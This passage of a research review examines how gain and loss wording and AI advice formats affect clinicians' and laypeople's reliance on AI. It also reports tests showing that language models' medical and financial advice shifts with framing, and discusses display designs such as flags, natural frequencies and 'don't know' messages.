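Earlier experiments had mixed results on whether the wording matters. Vicente and Matute describe one by Lacson and colleagues (2005), in which people looked for a target letter among others with the help of an automated aid. People used the aid differently depending on whether they read that it was 80% correct or 20% incorrect. Kim and Song (2020, 2023) used the same two figures for an AI that helped people choose what they would need to survive in a desert. Reading either figure made people trust the AI less and accept fewer of its suggestions, but the two wordings had similar effects.

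A driving experiment also found that wording had no significant effect on whether people followed an automated system's advice or how much they trusted the system. In *Effect of Reliability, Its Framing and Error Bias on Trust*, Li, Ye and colleagues (2025) put 30 people in a simulated automated car that approached a junction in fog and advised them to brake or drive on. Before each of 16 drives, participants read a description of the system, such as "a relatively high chance" of success or "a relatively low chance" of failure.

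The system's actual reliability had a large effect. People followed its advice 52% of the time when it was right in half the drives, 76% when it was right in three-quarters of them, and 100% when it was always right. They could see the junction and made the right choice in 98% of drives, so they had little reason to rely on the description. A reviewer with a scan that is hard to read and no quick way to check the AI might rely more on the description.

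### General warnings

Hospitals often can't give a reliable error rate for an AI on their own patients, but they can warn staff that it makes mistakes. Vicente and Matute tested such a warning in two further experiments with online participants, 198 in the first and 243 in the second. Everyone read that AI recommendations can help reduce human error, and some also read that AI systems can be biased and make wrong recommendations.

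The task was the same, except that the AI was now wrong about images with 60% dark cells. For about half the participants its mistakes were false alarms, and for the others they were misses. The second of these experiments added a group that read the warning but never saw any AI advice. The table gives the share of errors on the type of image that the AI got wrong:

| Experiment and group | First 60 images, AI on | Last 25 images, AI off |
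|---|---|---|
| Second experiment: warned, AI made false alarms | 15% | 14% |
| Second experiment: warned, AI made misses | 19% | 13% |
| Second experiment: not warned, AI made false alarms | 35% | 31% |
| Second experiment: not warned, AI made misses | 24% | 24% |
| Third experiment: warned | 32% | 15% |
| Third experiment: not warned | 35% | 24% |
| Third experiment: warned, never saw AI advice | 4% | 6% |

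In the second experiment, people who had read the warning made significantly fewer errors, but in the third, the same warning made no significant difference while the AI was on. These results may not conflict, because the third experiment could easily have missed an effect of the size found in the second. But the third gives a better idea of how much protection people need. People without AI made errors on 4% of these images, while people with AI made errors on about a third, whether or not they had read the warning.

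Vicente and Matute argue that the warning still helped once the AI was off, because it kept people from repeating the AI's mistakes. At that stage, unwarned people made significantly more errors than people who had never seen AI advice, while warned people did not. But the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly from each other, so the evidence is weaker than it sounds.

Whether the AI's mistakes were false alarms or misses made no significant difference in either experiment. Vicente and Matute had expected people to copy false alarms more readily because they seem less dangerous than misses. The results were in that direction. In the second experiment, unwarned people copied 35% of the false alarms and 24% of the misses. In the first, students made significantly more errors when the AI's mistakes were false alarms, but that comparison was unplanned and the researchers didn't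 confirm it later. The participants had no patients and no stated consequences for either error, so they had little reason to prefer the cautious choice.

All three experiments used a task that people could do almost perfectly without help. A warning that made them more sceptical could therefore do little harm, because they would usually be right when they ignored the AI. On a hard scan, the same scepticism might lead a radiologist to reject good advice. Vicente and Matute acknowledge this risk and cite Gaba and colleagues (2024), who found that people were less likely to trust a fair model when it came with a warning about bias.

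### Rewards and losses in the task

Loss wording may make people more willing to delegate work to an AI. In *Humans' Use of AI Assistance*, Bockstedt and Buckman (2025) let participants delegate a decision task to a human assistant or an AI. When participants earned money for good performance, they strongly preferred the human, even if they had seen the AI do better. When they started with a sum of money and lost some of it for poor performance, they delegated to the human and the AI at similar rates. The result held across different levels of task complexity and amounts of money.

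Loss aversion alone can't easily explain this. A loss-averse person might give every loss double weight, but that would apply to both assistants' mistakes and wouldn't change which assistant loses less. Loss aversion could matter if people also have a fixed dislike of using a machine, because the heavier losses would then outweigh that dislike. Bockstedt and Buckman's explanation is that loss wording made participants more aware of the situation. Participants might then have paid more attention to how well each assistant performed.

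Whichever explanation is right, the loss wording only partly corrected a bias against AI. If the AI had performed better than the human, participants who wanted to keep their money should have preferred it, so similar rates mean that some still chose the weaker assistant. Delegating a whole task is also different from reviewing a case with a suggestion on the screen. The finding may not be robust either, because *Casting out the devil with Beelzebub* (2024), a working paper about another laboratory experiment, reports that loss aversion seems to increase people's reluctance to use algorithms.

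Being more willing to use an AI can be a problem if the AI is mediocre. In *The Role of Heuristics and Biases During Complex Choices*, Gurney, Miller and Pynadath (2023) asked people online to find the best setting of two dials, each with 24 positions, and analysed results from 397 participants. Participants could learn the value of a combination only by trying it, and they could stop whenever they liked. They did the task twice alone and then twice with an AI that controlled one of the dials.

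Participants in the gain frame saw positive scores and tried to collect as many points as possible. Those in the loss frame saw negative scores and tried to lose as few as possible. The task was otherwise the same, and everyone earned a larger bonus for a better setting.

| | Gain frame | Loss frame |
|---|---|---|
| Change in number of settings tried, with AI compared with alone | −6.1 | −20.0 |
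| Change in adjusted score, with AI compared with alone | −0.03 (not significant) | −0.19 (significant) |

When the AI joined in, participants in the loss frame cut their effort about three times as much as those in the gain frame, and ended up with worse settings. Their scores fell by about 5% of the average score for participants working alone. Gurney and colleagues conclude that some of them trusted the AI too much. The AI was a simple program that sometimes deliberately accepted a worse setting to explore, and participants didn't know how it worked.

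Tiredness is another possible explanation, because the tasks with AI always came last. It would have affected both groups, but participants in the loss frame had tried more settings when they worked alone, so they may have been more tired and had more effort to cut. Gurney and colleagues found that effort fell sharply when the AI was introduced but not significantly between the other tasks, which suggests that tiredness was not the only cause. A group that did all four tasks alone would have been a better test.

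Some participants also saw the best possible score above the dials. On average, they tried 6 fewer settings with the AI than without it, while those who didn't see the score tried 19 fewer. Knowing the best possible score may have kept people from settling for whatever the AI had found, although their own scores still fell slightly with the AI.

Designers might also emphasise losses by making the stakes sound higher. In *Raising the Stakes*, Johnson (2025) asked 52 online participants to diagnose an invented bone disease in 40 computer-generated X-rays, first alone and then with an AI that was wrong about 12 of them. One group read that the disease was mild, and could lose a £1.50 bonus if their accuracy fell below 75%. The other group read that it was life-threatening and its treatment invasive. This group could lose £4.50 and needed 90% accuracy to keep it all.

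The group with higher stakes spent longer on each X-ray but made more errors on those that the AI got wrong. They may have made some of these errors even without the AI. When participants had first judged an X-ray correctly and the AI then got it wrong, the median participant kept the right answer 33% of the time with high stakes and 42% with low stakes. This difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.054).

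In the low-stakes group, participants who spent one standard deviation more time on an X-ray had about three times the odds of keeping a right answer, but extra time made almost no difference when the stakes were high. Johnson suggests that people under pressure may have doubted their own judgement or wanted to share responsibility with the AI.

Both groups stood to lose a bonus, so this experiment tested the size of the stakes rather than gain or loss wording. The disease, the money and the accuracy target all changed together, so any of them could have caused the difference. Bonuses for accuracy had no significant effect in the experiments by Beck and colleagues and by Agarwal and colleagues, so the description of the disease or the demanding target is a plausible cause. Johnson's measures combine misses with false alarms, so they can't show whether people became more cautious.

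### The wording of a prediction

For doctors, the most relevant question may be how an AI should word a patient's prognosis. *The Impact of Machine Learning Mortality Risk Prediction on Clinician Prognostic Accuracy* (Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues, 2025) gave 51 US oncologists descriptions of three imaginary patients with advanced lung cancer. For each patient, the oncologists estimated survival in months and decided whether to discuss the patient's wishes for future care and whether to refer the patient to palliative care, which aims to relieve symptoms and stress.

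The oncologists then read one sentence from a hypothetical algorithm and answered again. An absolute prediction gave a range, such as "18 to 24 months". A reference-dependent prediction described the patient relative to the oncologist's other patients, for instance as having a "poor prognosis". A third version gave both. Each oncologist saw all three versions, one per patient, and the researchers randomly matched versions to patients.

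| What the oncologists had read | Share of accurate survival estimates |
|---|---|
| No prediction | 54.9% |
| Reference-dependent prediction | 56.8% |
| Absolute prediction | 82.3% |
| Both | 88.2% |

An estimate counted as accurate if it was within 33% of a benchmark based on a published index. For a patient with a benchmark of 21 months, that meant about 14 to 28 months. The algorithm's ranges were centred on the same benchmark, so an oncologist could give an accurate answer just by copying them.

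The reference-dependent version gave no number of months, which is probably why it didn't help. Its meaning also depends on the doctor's other patients. A "poor prognosis" could mean a few months to an oncologist who sees mainly advanced lung cancer, and much longer to one who sees mainly early breast cancer. Parikh and colleagues took reference dependence from prospect theory, but their versions differ in information as well as wording. They didn't compare a chance of surviving with the matching chance of dying, so the experiment doesn't test a gain frame against a loss frame.

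After reading the predictions, oncologists changed only 1.3% of their decisions about discussing future care and 0.7% of those about palliative care, with no clear difference between the versions. Parikh and colleagues suggest that oncologists may have stuck to the decisions they had made moments earlier. The oncologists' new estimates may also not have crossed the point at which they would decide differently. None of the algorithm's sentences recommended an action, unlike the bail recommendations that influenced judges in Kentucky.

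The choice of patients also left little room for decisions to change. For the patient with the worst outlook, 94% of oncologists recommended palliative care before they saw a prediction. Only 43% did so for the patient with the best outlook, but the algorithm predicted she would live 30 to 40 months, which gave them little reason to refer her sooner. Guidelines recommend palliative care for all three patients whatever their predicted survival. A prediction would be more likely to change a decision when a doctor greatly overestimates how long a patient will live.

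### How far the results agree

The evidence on accuracy leans against a large difference between positive and negative wording. Lacson and colleagues found an effect, but Kim and Song, Li and colleagues, and Vicente and Matute did not show one. There is more evidence that telling people anything about an AI's mistakes makes them follow it less, but this isn't dependable, since the warning in Vicente and Matute's third experiment failed.

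The results on wording tasks in terms of losses are mixed. Loss wording made people more willing to delegate to an AI in Bockstedt and Buckman's studies and less careful when working with one in Gurney and colleagues' experiment. Both could be signs of greater reliance, but the working paper suggests that loss wording reduces reliance. None of these studies tested whether doctors respond differently when an AI reports an "8% chance of cancer" rather than a "92% chance of no cancer". An effect is plausible, because doctors respond to such wording in problems without AI.

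Vicente and Matute, Li and colleagues, Gurney and colleagues, Johnson, and Parikh and colleagues studied 1,146 people in total. Only 51 of them, the oncologists in Parikh and colleagues' study, took part as medical professionals. These oncologists judged imaginary patients and faced no risk of a complaint or lawsuit if they overrode the algorithm and were wrong.

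## Do AI systems give different or more cautious advice when the wording changes?

An AI's advice may reflect a framing effect before a reviewer sees it. Language models learn from text that people wrote, and they depend on the user's wording for the facts of a case. If a model recommends one treatment when the prompt includes "90% survive" and another when it includes "10% die", two doctors who describe the same patient differently could get different advice.

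Wang and Redelmeier (2024), in *Cognitive biases and artificial intelligence*, tested GPT-4 and Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro, both since replaced by newer models. They wrote two versions of a short clinical case for each of ten biases and told the models to answer as 500 different clinicians. GPT-4 recommended surgery for lung cancer in 75% of its answers when the case gave survival figures, and in 12% when it gave mortality figures. Petrova (2025), in *Artificial intelligence exhibits human-like cognitive errors in medical reasoning*, compares this gap of 63 percentage points with a gap of 34 points in earlier research on physicians. Gemini showed no framing effect on the same case.

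The specialty, experience and other traits of the invented clinicians made no significant difference to GPT-4's answers. The 500 answers are therefore closer to one respondent answering 500 times than to 500 separate opinions. Lung cancer surgery is also the best-known medical example of framing, so it was probably in GPT-4's training data.

### The same chance in two wordings

*FrameBench-HPS*, a test set from October 2026, covers many more cases. It is described in *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* by Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), who wrote 240 scenarios with the help of GPT-5, 60 each from healthcare, finance, education or careers, and law or consumer rights. In one scenario, a user is considering a treatment that their doctor recommends for a chronic condition. The gain version gives a 60% chance of a positive health outcome, and the loss version gives a 40% chance that the treatment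 will not lead to one. A neutral version gives the probability of a positive outcome. Each scenario has these three versions at four probabilities (20%, 40%, 60% and 80%), for a total of 2,880 prompts.

Seven models answered "yes", "no" or "uncertain" to each prompt and rated the risk of the action from 1 to 5. The recommendation differed between gain and loss wording in 32.4% of 6,644 comparisons, but it reversed between "yes" and "no" in 0.63%. Of the 2,153 changes, 1,301 were from "uncertain" under gain wording to "no" under loss wording, and another 681 were from "yes" to "uncertain". Loss wording therefore made the advice less favourable to the action in at least 92% of the changes.

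| Model | Recommendation changed | Reversed between yes and no | Average rise in stated risk under loss wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 63.3% | 2.0% | 0.73 |
| GPT-5 | 33.4% | 1.5% | 0.28 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 32.6% | 0.2% | 0.14 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 29.2% | 0.2% | 0.45 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 23.4% | 0.4% | 0.07 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.8% | 0.0% | 0.20 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 21.6% | 0.1% | 0.12 |

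Advice against acting isn't always cautious. It is when the action is a risky investment, but a patient who turns down treatment for a serious illness may get worse.

Across all seven models, loss wording raised the stated risk by 0.285 points on average. The rise was 0.535 points when the chance of success was 20% and 0.109 when it was 80%. This may be because the loss version contains an alarming figure of 80% in the first case but only 20% in the second. Three people also rated a sample of the answers without knowing which wording had produced them. They thought the answers to the loss wording made the action sound riskier, rating them 3.51 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.24 for the other answers.

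Models can also give different answers to the same prompt. Zhang and colleagues tested this with three of the models, using 32 scenarios they had rewritten to sound like ordinary conversation. The recommendation changed 7.1% of the time when they repeated the same wording and 34.3% of the time when they switched between gain and loss wording, so chance explains only a small part of the effect.

The information leakage argument applies strongly here because users choose their own wording. A user who writes that a treatment has a 40% chance of not working may be expressing doubt, and a sensible adviser might take that doubt into account. But if the user is a doctor who wants a second opinion, the advice would then partly reflect the doctor's own doubt, and the doctor could mistake it for independent evidence.

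### Standardising the probabilities

The wording effect nearly disappeared when Zhang and colleagues replaced both the gain and the loss statement with the same sentence, which gave the 60% chance of a positive outcome and the 40% chance of not getting one. Recommendations then changed in 6.7% of comparisons, down from 34.2%, and the average difference in stated risk fell from 0.363 points to about zero.

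This result is almost guaranteed, because once both versions contain the same sentence, the two prompts are identical and only random variation can make the answers differ. The 6.7% is close to the 7.1% that came from repeating one wording. Standardising removes the difference before the prompt reaches the model, so it doesn't make the model better at recognising equivalent statements. When the researchers instead told the models to work out both probabilities and ignore the phrasing, recommendations still changed in 22.8% of comparisons.

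A hospital could build the standard form into its software, provided the software can find the probability in what a doctor types. A remark such as "most patients do well on this" contains no number to convert. Advice that stays the same when the wording changes can also be wrong, and Zhang and colleagues didn't grade the advice, because most of their scenarios have no single correct answer.

### When a model can read more first

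A model may look up further information before it answers, which could make the original wording matter less. Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, tested this in November 2026 with variants of Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem, some of them about money, equipment or forest instead of people. Before choosing between the safe option and the gamble, a model could open up to two, three or four of seven cards, on matters such as cost, timing and the worst case. The table gives the drop in the share of safe choices when the wording changed from gains to losses:

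| Model | No cards | Up to 2 cards | Up to 4 cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79 points | 44 | 32 |
| Qwen3 235B | 69 | 2 | 10 |
| GPT-4.1 | 62 | 11 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60 | 36 | 66 |
| GPT-4o | 41 | 15 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27 | 17 | 7 |

The cards usually narrowed the gap, but this doesn't show that the models became less sensitive to wording. Most of the added details were drawbacks of the gamble. The models already chose the safe option nearly every time under gain wording, so these drawbacks could change only their choices under loss wording. The prompt format also differed when there were no cards. For GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, almost all of the remaining gap came from the scenario in which 400 people will die for certain, which closely resembles the 1981 original.

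Loss wording led these models to gamble, but it led models in FrameBench-HPS to advise against acting. People show the first pattern in risky-choice framing and the second in attribute framing. Designers therefore can't assume loss wording will make a model's advice more cautious.

### Why reasoning models resist framing in some tests

Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, tested whether gain and loss wording changed how 20 AI models chose between gambles. The wording had little effect on the reasoning models, which their developers had trained to work through mathematical problems. It had a large effect on the conversational models, larger than its effect on 360 people who faced the same gambles.

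The reasoning models included Gemini 2.5 Pro, which changed its recommendation in 32.6% of the FrameBench-HPS comparisons, and GPT-5.1. The closely related GPT-5 changed its recommendation in 33.4%. The conflict is therefore more likely due to the tasks than to the models.

A model can solve each of Ge and colleagues' gambles by calculating the average payoff. In one, the choice is between an 80% chance of winning 5,000 and a certain 3,500. The gamble is worth 4,000 on average, so it is better for anyone who wants the highest average payoff. In the loss version, the choice is between an 80% chance of losing 5,000 and a certain loss of 3,500. That gamble loses 4,000 on average, so the certain loss is better. Because the two versions describe different outcomes, the test doesn't show whether a model can recognise the same outcome in two wordings.

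Step-by-step reasoning may protect a model from changes in wording mainly when a calculation gives the answer. A 60% chance that a treatment will help isn't enough to decide whether to start it, because the decision also depends on the size of the benefit, the side effects and how much the patient minds them. Arithmetic doesn't settle Chandramouli and Gernand's disease problem either, since both options save 200 people on average. Their models answered without step-by-step reasoning, so their results don't show whether reasoning would have helped. Researchers could test this by giving reasoning models gambles with equal averages, described once as gains and once as losses.

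The answer format may also matter. Ge and colleagues made the models pick one of two options, while most changes in FrameBench-HPS were into or out of "uncertain". A forced choice can hide a large change in how strongly a model favours an option. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues, 2026) reports this effect in Jev, a model that returns a choice and a probability for each option. In the original disease problem, loss wording lowered the share of choices for the certain option only from 100% to 97%, but it raised the average probability that Jev gave the risky option by 34 percentage points. In an adapted version, loss wording lowered that probability by 11 points.

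A question can also suggest an answer without mentioning a probability. In *This Treatment Works, Right?*, Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave eight models summaries of the same clinical trials and asked, for example, whether a treatment works or whether it does not work. The two answers agreed about the evidence in 72.0% of pairs, compared with 76.2% when the researchers asked the positive question twice. The effect is small compared with the models' ordinary inconsistency, perhaps because the prompts included the evidence. It grew in longer conversations in which the user kept pressing the same view.

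### Extra tests and referrals

A model may also lean towards caution whatever the wording. In a 2026 study in NEJM AI, researchers gave 20 general-purpose language models 200 anonymised notes from outpatient and emergency visits and asked for a care plan. They priced each plan at Medicare rates and compared it with the plan in the physician's note. According to TechTarget's *AI's recommendations cost 3x more than physician care plans*, the models' plans cost $314 a visit on average and the physicians' plans $97. Averages for individual models ranged from $209 to $599.

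Added tests account for about half of the difference. The models recommended $176 of tests per visit, compared with $71 for physicians. Physicians ordered no tests at 66.5% of visits, and the models added some at 45% to 79% of those, often routine blood panels. Specialist referrals account for most of the rest, about $111 a visit, according to Hi-News.ru's *Нейросети советуют больше анализов, чем врачи. В чём подвох?*. The totals exclude drug prices.

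The researchers write that this pattern "parallels human defensive medicine". A model can't be sued, so the comparison describes what the model orders but doesn't explain why. It may have picked up doctors' habits from medical texts. Hi-News.ru suggests that listing tests may also be easier for a model than ruling them out, since it has only the notes to work from.

In nearly a fifth of the AI plans, the added care was justified because it followed clinical guidelines and covered something the physician had left out. Prompts that told the models to save money lowered the cost of their plans, but even with the most frugal prompt, the AI plans cost 1.4 times as much as the physicians' plans.

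Models recommend much less unnecessary care when they judge one intervention at a time and the right answer is clear. *ИИ-модели проверили на медицинских рекомендациях* (2026) describes a study in which researchers in Israel gave six models 225 scenarios, three times each. For example, a young man whose back hurts after moving furniture doesn't need a scan, but a woman with past breast cancer and new back pain at night may well need one. The models recommended an unnecessary test or treatment in 5.4% of cases and advised against a necessary one in 0.6%. Under the signal detection formulas, these rates give a d′ of about 4.1 and a c of about −0.45, so the models distinguished necessary from unnecessary care very well and leaned somewhat towards intervening.

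The unnecessary recommendations were concentrated where doctors disagree. The Jewish Chronicle's *AI chatbots can identify unnecessary medical tests* gives rates of 42.8% for ultrasound of small thyroid nodules and 28.3% for heart tracings in low-risk patients. On the same disputed cases, one model recommended unnecessary tests less than 10% of the time and another 80%. Switching models alone could therefore change how cautious a hospital's AI advice is.

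### Missed emergencies and omitted care

Other tests found that models recommended too little care. In *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models*, Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026) cite a study by Ramaswamy and colleagues of ChatGPT Health, a version of OpenAI's chatbot for medical questions. It recommended less urgent care than the patient needed in up to 52% of emergencies. In *I Invented a Headache to Test AI. Here's What I Found*, Dubois adds that ChatGPT Health recommended an outpatient appointment for diabetic ketoacidosis, a complication of diabetes that needs emergency treatment.

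ChatGPT Health also got only 35% of the non-urgent cases right. If most of those errors recommended too much care, its answers clustered around the middle levels of urgency. Making it recommend hospital more often would catch more emergencies but also send more people who don't need to go. Some cases included a friend's or relative's opinion, such as a husband who thought the problem was a muscle strain. These opinions made the advice less urgent, even though they came from people without medical training.

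Researchers at Stanford and Harvard tested 31 models on 100 real questions that family doctors and other generalists sent to specialists. ZDNet Korea's *AI 의사 못 믿겠네…심각한 오류 4건 중 3건이 '진단 누락'* reports that 76.6% of the severe errors were omissions, such as leaving out an essential blood test or a referral. The models that made only high-confidence recommendations weren't the safest. GPT-5's advice became safer when the researchers told it to be less restrained, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's advice became less safe when they told it to be more restrained.

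These omissions don't establish omission bias. A model may leave out a test because it did not identify the test as an option, and a missing test may do more harm than an unnecessary one.

The omissions are also consistent with the costly care plans, because a plan can include five routine blood tests and still lack the one the patient needs. The cost researchers compared each plan with a physician's orders, whereas the Stanford and Harvard researchers had specialists rate how much each action would help or harm the patient. A model that produces more expensive plans therefore isn't necessarily less likely to omit needed care.

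### Telling a model which error is worse

If a model's default threshold is wrong for a clinic, the clinic can try telling it how bad each type of error is. Liu and colleagues tested this with four older models, asking them to use the records of 768 women to judge whether each was at high or low risk of diabetes. Without instructions, the models erred heavily towards false alarms, calling 88% to 98% of the women with diabetes high-risk but also 51% to 72% of those without it.

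The researchers then told the models how many times worse one error was than the other, using ratios up to 20 to 1 in each direction and three phrasings of the same statement. A model should become more likely to answer "high" as misses are described as worse, and more likely to answer "low" as false alarms are described as worse. Only 2 of the 12 combinations of model and phrasing passed this test. The two larger models passed with the original phrasing but failed with both rewordings. With one rewording, one of the larger models moved towards "low" as misses were described as worse.

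A clinic that writes "a missed diagnosis is ten times as serious as an unnecessary alert" therefore can't assume that the model will apply a threshold of 1/(1 + 10), or 9%. These models answered in a single word, and a model that reasons first might do better. It may be safer to have the model estimate the probability and ordinary software apply the threshold, though the estimate could still depend on how someone described the patient.

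### From the advice to the decision

These tests measured only the advice, so its effect on reviewers needs separate evidence. The researchers who priced the care plans argue that the full extra cost would arise only if no clinician checked the orders, but they didn't test how many orders a clinician would cancel. Physicians in Goh and colleagues' trial often changed their answers after reading GPT-4's advice, while the oncologists studied by Parikh and colleagues hardly changed their decisions after reading a prediction.

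A direct test would generate advice from the gain and loss versions of the same case, show each version's advice to randomly chosen reviewers along with identical patient records, and compare their decisions. The most common change in FrameBench-HPS, from "uncertain" to "no", may matter more to reviewers than its size suggests, because a doctor who goes ahead after a "no" has to override the AI, while "uncertain" leaves the decision open.

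## Which ways of giving AI advice leave room for the reviewer's own judgement?

A hospital that worries about over-adherence can change what advice its AI shows, when and how often. The aim is for reviewers to follow wrong advice less often while still benefiting from right advice. An experiment that includes only wrong advice can't show whether a change is worthwhile, because doctors who ignored the AI entirely would also avoid being misled.

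### Describing a risk without naming an action

If a reviewer already sees the AI's full risk score, a recommendation based on that score adds no information. In McLaughlin and Spiess's model, it only adds pressure to agree, so the designer does better by leaving it out.

*Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2022) compared the effects of prescriptive and descriptive advice on 438 clinicians and 516 other people. Participants read eight summaries of calls to an invented crisis hotline, each about a man in a mental health emergency. They could send medical help or call the police, but were told to call the police only if they thought the man might turn violent. The researchers randomly varied the man's race and whether the summary mentioned that he was Muslim.

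One group had no AI. The others saw advice from a language model that the researchers had trained either to treat all the men alike or to suggest the police more often for Black and Muslim men. Prescriptive advice told participants to call for police or medical help. Descriptive advice was a flag for risk of violence, or no flag. The table shows how an AI suggestion to call the police, or a flag, multiplied the odds that participants would do so:

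| Advice | Clinicians | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Unbiased AI, prescriptive | 2.74 | 2.87 |
| Biased AI, prescriptive | 2.82 | 3.82 |
| Unbiased AI, descriptive | 1.57 | 1.18 |
| Biased AI, descriptive | 0.87 | 0.99 |

A clinician who would otherwise call the police in 30% of cases would call them in 55% after prescriptive advice from the biased AI, and in 40% after an unbiased flag. The biased flags had no detectable effect.

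Clinicians without AI were no more likely to call the police for Black or Muslim men. Their odds of calling the police were about 1.5 times as high for each group when the AI gave biased prescriptive advice, but there was no such difference when it gave biased flags.

Flags therefore protected clinicians from the biased AI, but they may also have weakened the influence of the unbiased one. A rough calculation from the reported intervals suggests that the drop from 2.74 to 1.57 could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.07), while the drop from 2.82 to 0.87 almost certainly isn't. Participants who weren't clinicians showed no clear response to either kind of flag, so for them descriptive advice was much like no advice. The experiment had no right answers, so it can't show whether following the unbiased AI improved anyone's decisions.

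Adam and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have ignored the biased flags because there were unreasonably many. If so, clinicians might find it harder to resist an AI that flagged a normal number of calls but picked the wrong men. The prescriptive and descriptive advice also differed in more than wording, because when the AI detected no risk of violence, participants with prescriptive advice read a recommendation to send medical help, while those with descriptive advice saw nothing.

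A later experiment gives less reason to leave recommendations out. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) asked 35 surgeons, physicians and other trauma providers to decide, against a countdown clock, whether each of 12 simulated patients needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. For some patients, a display gathered the vital signs and examination findings as they came in. For others, it also gave a risk prediction and a recommendation at the end. A quarter of the recommendations were deliberately wrong.

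The odds of a correct decision were 1.8 times as high with information and recommendations as with no AI, and 1.26 times as high with information alone. Only the first increase was statistically significant, but the two displays didn't differ significantly (p = 0.15).

The timing of the answers suggests that the recommendations had little effect. Many providers settled on an answer before any recommendation appeared, when the two displays still worked in the same way. Yet 64% of these early answers were right for patients with the recommendation display, compared with 55% for patients with the information display. Among later answers, the gap was smaller, at 68% and 65%. Wrong recommendations accompanied 102 decisions, but providers only twice switched to a wrong answer after seeing one.

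The providers disagreed about whether they wanted recommendations. Eighteen took them into account and twelve ignored them. One surgical resident expected to be more afraid of going against the AI in a real emergency, which the experiment couldn't reproduce. Some intensive care clinicians interviewed for *Exploring the Requirements of Clinicians for Explainable AI Decision Support Systems* (2024) also preferred to see the data and decide for themselves.

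### Showing both outcomes as counts

The wording of descriptive advice can still emphasize the loss, as "8% chance of cancer" does. A display could instead show both outcomes as *natural frequencies*, which are counts of people from one group: "Of 64 women with a flag like this, 4 have cancer and 60 do not."

Counts also save the reviewer a calculation. Suppose a radiologist knows only that the AI has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 94%. To work out how likely a flagged woman is to have cancer, the radiologist also needs to know how common cancer is. If 5 women in 1,000 have it, the AI flags 4 of them and about 60 of the other 995, so about 1 flag in 16 is right. A radiologist who skips this step might take a flag to mean an 80% chance of cancer.

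The reasons to expect a benefit come mostly from experiments that used written problems without AI. Adding survival figures to mortality figures made people less wary of surgery, and Macchi and Zulato's clearer format removed the framing effect. A display should also consistently count either harmed or unharmed patients, since mixing the two swayed the students in Peng and colleagues' experiment. None of these experiments shows how clinicians would respond to an AI's flag presented this way.

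Showing both counts keeps all the information in the advice, so there is little risk of losing the benefit when the AI is right. It should also help reviewers who misjudge how reliable a flag is. But reviewers still can't tell from the counts which of the 64 women have cancer, and the counts wouldn't remove a radiologist's fear of being blamed for overruling a flag. The counts must also come from similar patients, because the same AI will have a different share of false flags where cancer is more common. Even a balanced sentence has to put one outcome first, and the experiments on query theory suggest the order could matter.

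### Recommending less often

An AI could also give a recommendation less often if reviewers follow it too readily. In McLaughlin and Spiess's worked example, the AI recommends "safe" when its evidence M is above a cut-off of 1/2. A reviewer who fears blame for a miss overrides too few of these recommendations. Raising the cut-off makes the AI recommend "safe" less often, so this fear affects fewer decisions. McLaughlin and Spiess prove, under some technical conditions and for small extra losses, that the more a reviewer fears going against a recommendation, the less often the AI should give it.

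In the example, however, the benefit is tiny. If m is the cut-off and the penalty for a miss after a "safe" recommendation is 3, the expected loss is

0.375 × m² + 0.398 × (1 − m)²

Without blame, both multipliers would be 0.375 and the best cut-off would be 0.5. Blame raises the best cut-off to 0.515, but using that cut-off lowers the expected loss only from 0.1932 to 0.1931.

Adding a third message, "don't know", helps much more. The AI gives it when M is in the middle of its range, and the reviewer then decides without any recommendation to defy. With the best cut-offs in each case, the expected losses are:

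| Reviewer | "Safe" or "risky" only | "Don't know" added |
|---|---|---|
| No extra loss | 0.188 | 0.125 |
| Blame (Δ_II = 3) | 0.193 | 0.127 |
| Loss aversion (λ = 2) | 0.204 | 0.132 |

The loss-averse reviewer gains the most, but most of that gain is unrelated to loss aversion. It comes from having three possible messages, which carry more information than two, so a reviewer who feels no pressure improves almost as much.

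McLaughlin and Spiess also prove that an AI with a "don't know" option can always be designed so that the reviewer using it does at least as well as either the reviewer or the AI would alone. The designer can choose the better of two designs. If the AI always answers "don't know", the reviewer's decisions don't change. If it recommends what it would do itself, the resulting decisions are at least as good as its own, because a reviewer who dreads being wrong overrides it only on strong evidence. The proof assumes that "don't know" puts no pressure on the reviewer and that the reviewer understands when the AI uses it.

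If the AI shows risk scores instead of recommendations, withholding a score removes information, which would worsen the decisions of a reviewer who used every score correctly. But a score close to the decision threshold gives little information about which action is better, and it can still push the reviewer towards one of them. McLaughlin and Spiess show that hiding a narrow band of these scores can therefore improve the decisions of a reviewer who is influenced in this way.

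### A hiring experiment with and without silence

McLaughlin and Spiess later tested several ways of giving AI recommendations in a preregistered online experiment with 1,083 people. Each participant decided whether to hire each of 25 invented applicants. Whether an applicant was good depended on the job and on the applicant's personality type, labelled A to E. Participants saw the job, and the AI saw only the personality type. All the engineers were good, as were 60% of the sales applicants and 40% of the communications applicants. The best possible decisions based on either the job or the personality type alone would be correct 76% of the time.

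One AI recommended what it would have done by itself, which was to hire everyone except type A. Another gave the best advice for non-engineers, on the assumption that participants didn't need help with engineers. The only difference was that it also recommended against type E, because most of the good applicants of that type were engineers. Each AI also had a version that gave the same advice but made no recommendation about types B and C. The table shows the share of correct decisions, which was 69.5% for participants without AI.

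| | Always recommends | Silent about types B and C |
|---|---|---|
| Recommends what it would do alone | 76.2% | 78.8% |
| Recommends for the applicants people find hard | 81.6% | 80.1% |

Changing the advice on type E raised accuracy by 5.4 percentage points. Withholding advice raised accuracy by 2.6 points with the ordinary AI, but with the better one accuracy fell slightly, possibly by chance. Participants who saw the best-performing AI overrode 26% of its recommendations, compared with 20% for the ordinary AI. They mostly knew to hire engineers regardless of its recommendation, so its wrong advice about them did little harm.

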